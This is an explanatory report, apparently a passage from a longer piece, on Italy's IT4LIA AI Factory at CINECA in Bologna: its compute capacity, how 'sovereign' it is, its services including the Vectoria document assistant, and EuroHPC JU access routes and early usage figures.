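A model's scale is often measured by the amount of calculation needed to train it. If all 8,000 GPUs trained one model for 30 days in dense BF16 at 40% of their peak, a reasonable figure for a well-run project, they would carry out about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. This is 8,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or 8 × 10¹⁸, calculations per second for 2.6 million seconds. On the same assumptions, Leonardo would carry out less than a quarter as many.

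A training run of 10²⁶ operations, about five times as large, would occupy the whole machine for almost five months, or about half that if all of it could run in FP8 at the same efficiency.

No one is likely to get the whole machine for five months, because CINECA and EuroHPC JU must divide it among many users. A project with a tenth of the GPUs for 30 days could carry out about 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

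That is still far more than most small companies need. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. A model with 7 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text would need about 4 × 10²² operations, which 100 of the new GPUs could complete in five days. Adapting an existing model to a company's documents usually takes much less computation. For IT4LIA's main users, the machine's size matters mostly because it can run many such projects at once.

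### How far the machine is "sovereign"

EuroHPC JU says that IT4LIA will support "secure and sovereign AI infrastructure". In the contract announcement, Gabriella Scipione of CINECA also spoke of European values on "technological autonomy". The case for this rests on control of the machine, which an EU body will own and an Italian public consortium will run in Bologna. European and Italian institutions will decide who may use it. A company that trains a model there can keep its data in the EU, under EU law, without handing it to an American cloud provider. This could determine whether a hospital or public administration can carry out a project at all.

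The technology is mostly American. NVIDIA supplies the GPUs, the main processors, the network and part of the software, while Dell supplies the servers and VAST Data the storage platform. The new machine is less European than Leonardo and LISA, which also have NVIDIA chips but come from the French manufacturer Bull. Bologna is typical in relying on NVIDIA, which says that its technology powers over 90% of Europe's AI factory buildout.

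Owning the machine would offer some protection if the United States restricted exports of AI chips to Europe, because the GPUs already in Bologna would keep working. But CINECA would still need spare parts and software updates, and Europe would need a new supplier when the machine wore out. Programs written for NVIDIA's software can also be costly to move to other chips, which weakens Europe's position when it negotiates the next purchase.

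The section with Axelera and SiPearl chips is the only part of the design that directly addresses this dependence. It could give European chip designers a demanding customer and practical experience, but it handles only inference, so it could not replace the NVIDIA GPUs for training. "Sovereign" fairly describes the control over data and access, but not the technology supply.

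## Services and how users get computing time

CINECA and its partners help IT4LIA's users with their AI projects. Most companies apply for computing time to EuroHPC JU, which has separate forms and rules for each size of project.

### What users bring and what they get back

CINECA groups the services into data, AI work, sector advice and training. Pascolo's *Una fabbrica di AI per l'innovazione aziendale* describes each one in a line for companies. The table covers the data and AI work groups and adds what a user would typically bring.

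| Service | What the user brings | What the user gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Data discovery | A problem, but not enough data | Help with finding and understanding relevant datasets |
| Data creation | Too few real examples, or examples too sensitive to use | Synthetic data, meaning artificial examples for training or testing |
| Data preparation | Raw records with errors or personal details | Clean, anonymised data |
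| Data management | Data scattered over several systems | Secure, organised access to it |
| AI setup | A program that runs on an office computer or in a commercial cloud | A version that runs on the supercomputer |
| AI development | A design or an early model | Help with building and training the model |
| AI test | A trained model | Controlled tests of how well it performs and scales |
| AI trust | A system on its way to customers | Advice on security, transparency and the law |

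The AI trust service covers the EU's AI Act, which sets the strictest rules for systems that could do the most harm. EuroHPC JU promised that the service would include bias detection, security audits and guidance on the regulations. This could save a small company a good deal in legal fees, but the company would still be responsible for complying with the law.

IT4LIA offers sector advice for agriculture and food, cybersecurity, earth sciences and manufacturing. Scipione lists two kinds: general advice and help building a prototype. For example, a manufacturer could bring sensor records from its machines and get help with a model that predicts breakdowns. Pascolo's other manufacturing examples include monitoring production lines, checking quality and saving energy.

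Training ranges from self-paced online courses to hackathons and internships. IT4LIA has two matchmaking tools, AI4I's System User Knowledge platform and LinkUp.

### Vectoria, a private assistant for company documents

Vectoria, now in its second version, lets an organisation build a chatbot that answers questions from its own contracts, manuals and procedures. It began at EuroCC Italy, the national competence centre for supercomputing, which presented it with IT4LIA in a free webinar on 5 November 2026 (Panagia, 2026, *Vectoria Webinar*).

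The method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In a typical RAG system, software splits the documents into short passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an employee asks a question, the software converts the question the same way and looks for the passages with the closest numbers. It then gives those passages to a language model, which writes an answer based on them.

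With RAG, a company that changes a procedure only has to replace the document, not retrain the language model. Employees can also trace an answer to its source, which matters because the model may give a confident answer based on the wrong passage if the search misses the right one.

Vectoria runs on private infrastructure, so the documents stay within the organisation. A company can start with open-source software on its own server or workstation and move to a supercomputer only when it has a large volume of documents. Many small companies may therefore find IT4LIA's software and advice more useful than its computing time.

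### What was promised and what is available

Before the services opened, EuroHPC JU published a list of what IT4LIA would provide. The most specific promise was to fund up to 30 proofs of concept a year, which are small trials that let startups and SMEs see whether an idea works before they invest in it. The three-year EU grant for services would therefore cover at most 90.

IT4LIA also promised to develop open-source AI models for each of its sectors, which companies could adapt instead of starting from nothing. Its other promises included a catalogue of datasets linked to a national data registry, a central collection of pre-trained models, and paid internships for students and job seekers.

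By March 2026, Scipione counted 27 available services. They fall into the same four groups as the promises, so the catalogue broadly matches the plan. But "available" means only that users can request a service. Scipione's figures don't include a count of funded proofs of concept or a list of released sector models, the two promises that would be easiest to check.

Some progress is visible on the rest. By October 2026, the website where Panagia announced the webinar had sections for internships, a training calendar and a repository. Its menu no longer listed the separate data analytics service that Pascolo had presented to companies, though CINECA may have merged it into another service.

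### The European routes to computing time

EuroHPC JU has three routes to computing time for companies and one for science. The company routes differ mainly in how much time they offer, which Scipione gives in GPU-hours. The conditions in the table come from EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories*, *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, *AI Factories Access Calls* and *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025).

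| Route | For whom | GPU-hours | Duration | Time to a decision or access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Startups, SMEs and other industrial beginners | Up to 5,000 | 1 to 3 months | Access within 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Startups and SMEs that know supercomputers | Up to 50,000 | 1 to 3 months | Approval within 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Companies with large AI projects | Over 50,000 | Up to 1 year | Evaluation after one of two monthly cut-offs |
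| AI for Science | Researchers, public bodies and companies in EU-funded research | 80,000 to 360,000 | 6 months | Access within 1 month of a cut-off |

Playground and Fast Lane are first come, first served. A Playground applicant fills in a short form explaining why the project is relevant, and EuroHPC JU checks only that the applicant is eligible and the project is technically feasible. A full Playground grant covers about 52 days of continuous use of one of Leonardo's four-GPU nodes, enough to test an idea or adapt a small model.

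A panel of experts evaluates Large Scale applications. For AI for Science, reviewers judge excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality of the plan. AI for Science had six cut-offs in 2026, the last on 11 December. A researcher who just missed the 30 October cut-off would have to wait six weeks for the next one, then up to another month for access.

EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) allows some applicants to skip the evaluation. Companies with certain awards from the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, a funding programme for startups, get priority on the industrial routes, and EU-funded research projects get priority on the science route.

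Applicants can be based outside Italy and outside the EU. For its older supercomputers, EuroHPC JU lists 44 eligible countries and territories, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Ukraine. On all three company routes the applicant chooses the AI Factory, but Playground and Fast Lane users can have access to only one system at a time.

The policy also limits each group's computing time. In June 2025, the industrial routes together could receive up to 30% of the EU's share, and AI for Science up to 25%. If the EU has half of a machine's time, companies can get at most 15% of the total. On an 8,000-GPU machine like the one on order, that would be about 10.5 million GPU-hours a year, enough for 210 Fast Lane projects of the maximum size. However, EuroHPC JU set these limits before it ordered the machine and could choose higher ones for a computer built for AI.

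### Who pays

Computing time is free for startups and SMEs working on AI if they use it for innovation. Other companies can buy time at commercial rates, according to *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, published by the operators of the Finnish supercomputer LUMI. Time is also free for publicly funded research and for industrial work within a joint project funded by Horizon Europe or the Digital Europe programme.

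CINECA's rules for its other services are similar. Eligible startups, SMEs, public administrations and academic institutions get these services free, while others receive what Pascolo calls "tailored offerings". Companies in Emilia-Romagna may also benefit from services the region plans to fund.

In return, EuroHPC JU requires users to submit a report when their computing time runs out, acknowledge the computer in any publications and help publicise the results. A startup that wants to keep its work confidential should check these terms before applying.

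A company that gets free computing time still has to pay its largest other cost, usually staff. EuroHPC JU invited two EU projects to address this at its *User Forum Webinar* (2026) in November. MINERVA gives AI users technical support, and FF+ offers funding to SMEs and startups.

### A worked application

A startup that trains a model on 64 GPUs for three weeks needs 32,256 GPU-hours (64 GPUs × 21 days × 24 hours). This is more than six times the Playground limit but within Fast Lane's limit of 50,000.

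On Leonardo, the job would occupy 16 nodes. At 40% of peak BF16 speed, the same assumption used for the new machine, it would carry out about 1.4 × 10²² calculations, enough to train a model with 7 billion parameters on roughly 350 billion tokens of text. The new machine's GPUs would do about eight times as many calculations in the same number of GPU-hours.

The startup could ask for a one-month allocation, but two months would be safer. Three weeks of computing leaves little time in a month for waiting in the queue, fixing errors and repeating a failed run. It would also make sense to ask for more than 32,256 hours, since test runs use time too. The Fast Lane limit allows another 17,744 hours.

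If EuroHPC JU keeps to its target, the startup would have approval within four working days. But Fast Lane is for people who already know how to use a supercomputer. A team without that experience could begin with a few thousand hours on Playground, learn to run its program on several nodes, and then apply for Fast Lane with a better estimate of what it needs.

### The Italian national calls

CINECA also planned six calls of its own for Italian users. In March 2026 Scipione announced them as "available soon", with these sizes:

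- for companies, 1,500, 10,000 or up to 100,000 GPU-hours
- for researchers, 1,000, between 1,000 and 10,000, or between 10,000 and 250,000 GPU-hours

As of early December 2026, there seems to have been no announcement that the calls have opened. Until they open, the European routes are the safer choice for a company.

The delay probably matters more to researchers than to companies. The European science route starts at about 80,000 GPU-hours in Scipione's list, far too much for a doctoral student who wants to test a method. The two smallest research calls would cover smaller projects like this. Companies already have Playground and Fast Lane for small and medium-sized projects, so the national calls would mainly give them more capacity.

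CINECA is also working with CDP, Italy's state-controlled development bank, to offer companies access to supercomputers for pilot projects in industrial AI (Salerno, *AI industriale, CDP e Cineca insieme per facilitare l’accesso al supercalcolo*, 30 November 2026). Salerno gives Irritec and Tea Tek as examples.

Working through CDP fits a 2025 plan to use existing organisations as "AI Gates" that would promote IT4LIA and direct people to its services (Regione Emilia-Romagna's *IT4LIA for AI Factory*). As a development bank, CDP already knows many industrial companies that would not think to contact a supercomputing centre.

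### Use by March 2026

Scipione reported 461 AI projects with a total allocation of 38 million GPU-hours. This is almost a third of the roughly 121 million GPU-hours that Leonardo's 13,824 GPUs could provide in a year of continuous use, which is substantial for a service in its first year.

The average is about 82,000 GPU-hours per project, or nine GPUs running for a year. Since this is well above the Fast Lane limit, large projects must account for much of the total. A typical startup on Playground or Fast Lane received far less than the average.

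The projects came through both European and national calls. Scipione shows the split in a bar chart without percentages, so the exact shares are unclear. The six new calls had not opened, so the national projects presumably came from CINECA's existing programmes for Italian users. If so, some of the 461 would probably have received computing time even without IT4LIA, and the total overstates what the AI Factory has added.

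A separate chart covers 147 industrial users supported through the European calls. If the values follow the order of the legend, they were 58 startups, 51 SMEs, 9 large companies, 26 universities and research centres, and 3 others. Startups and SMEs would make up about three-quarters of the total, as the programme intended. It is surprising to find universities and research centres in an industrial category, but they may have been partners of companies.

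Scipione also counted 108 "reached innovators", people or organisations that had been in touch with IT4LIA. Of these, 44 were startups, 42 SMEs, 12 public administrations, 8 academic users and 2 large companies. Scipione classified 89 contacts by purpose: 34 had a project, 21 had an idea, 30 were curious and 4 wanted other services.

Fewer innovators had contacted IT4LIA than had obtained computing time through the European industrial calls. Many users probably went straight to EuroHPC JU's application portal. This suggests that IT4LIA's computing side was further along than its advisory side in March. However, the two groups may overlap, and Scipione doesn't give the period for either count.

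These figures don't measure results. An allocation is permission to use computing time, and users often leave part of it unused because a project starts late or a program doesn't work. The figures also don't show how many projects led to a product, brought in revenue or would have gone ahead on a commercial cloud. EuroHPC JU or CINECA could provide some of this information by publishing a summary of the final reports that users must submit.

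### How well the service works for startups

There is very little independent evidence on IT4LIA's services. The main academic study, *AI Factories as the Backbone for Driving AI Ecosystem in the EU* (Katrandzhieva, 2026), examines how AI Factories and their countries differ, especially the gap between France and Germany and the rest of the EU, but doesn't test whether startups get useful help. No auditor's report or user survey on IT4LIA appears to exist, so most of the evidence comes from the organisations that run the programme.

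Getting time on public supercomputers has long been slow. EuroHPC JU says peer review takes four months on its traditional routes for large projects, and six for the very largest. A startup may have changed its product by then. EuroHPC JU (2025) said it had made applications simpler and faster, and that Playground and Fast Lane projects could start "within just a few days".

Approval within two or four working days would be a big improvement, and the rules make it plausible because neither route involves a competition. But these times are targets, and there are no published figures on how often EuroHPC JU meets them. Even after approval, a job may have to wait for free nodes.

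Lack of capacity is the better-documented problem. Sometime in the first half of 2026, EuroHPC JU closed Leonardo and Luxembourg's MeluXina to new AI for Science projects because of high demand. EuroHPC JU has since removed the notice, but the funding website Granted AI kept a copy. Both the science call and EuroHPC JU's Playground page still warn that parts of some machines may be unavailable.

In that case, EuroHPC JU advises applicants to choose another system. This is reasonable for a researcher who only needs GPUs, and it is one of the advantages of a European network. It works less well for a startup that has already prepared its project with CINECA, because support comes from the AI Factory whose computer the applicant selects. The startup might have to adapt its software to a different machine and start again with new advisers. LISA should have eased the shortage in Bologna from the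 summer of 2026, and the new supercomputer should ease it much more.

EuroHPC JU also points to successful users. Its November webinar presented a life sciences project and an atmospheric physics project by Peter Ukkonen of Oxford University. These projects show that people can do serious work on the machines, but the organiser chose them, and research projects are weak evidence that startups can do the same. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* advertises "free, customised support" for small companies. Judging the quality of that support would require data on how many companies asked for it, how long they waited and whether they came back.
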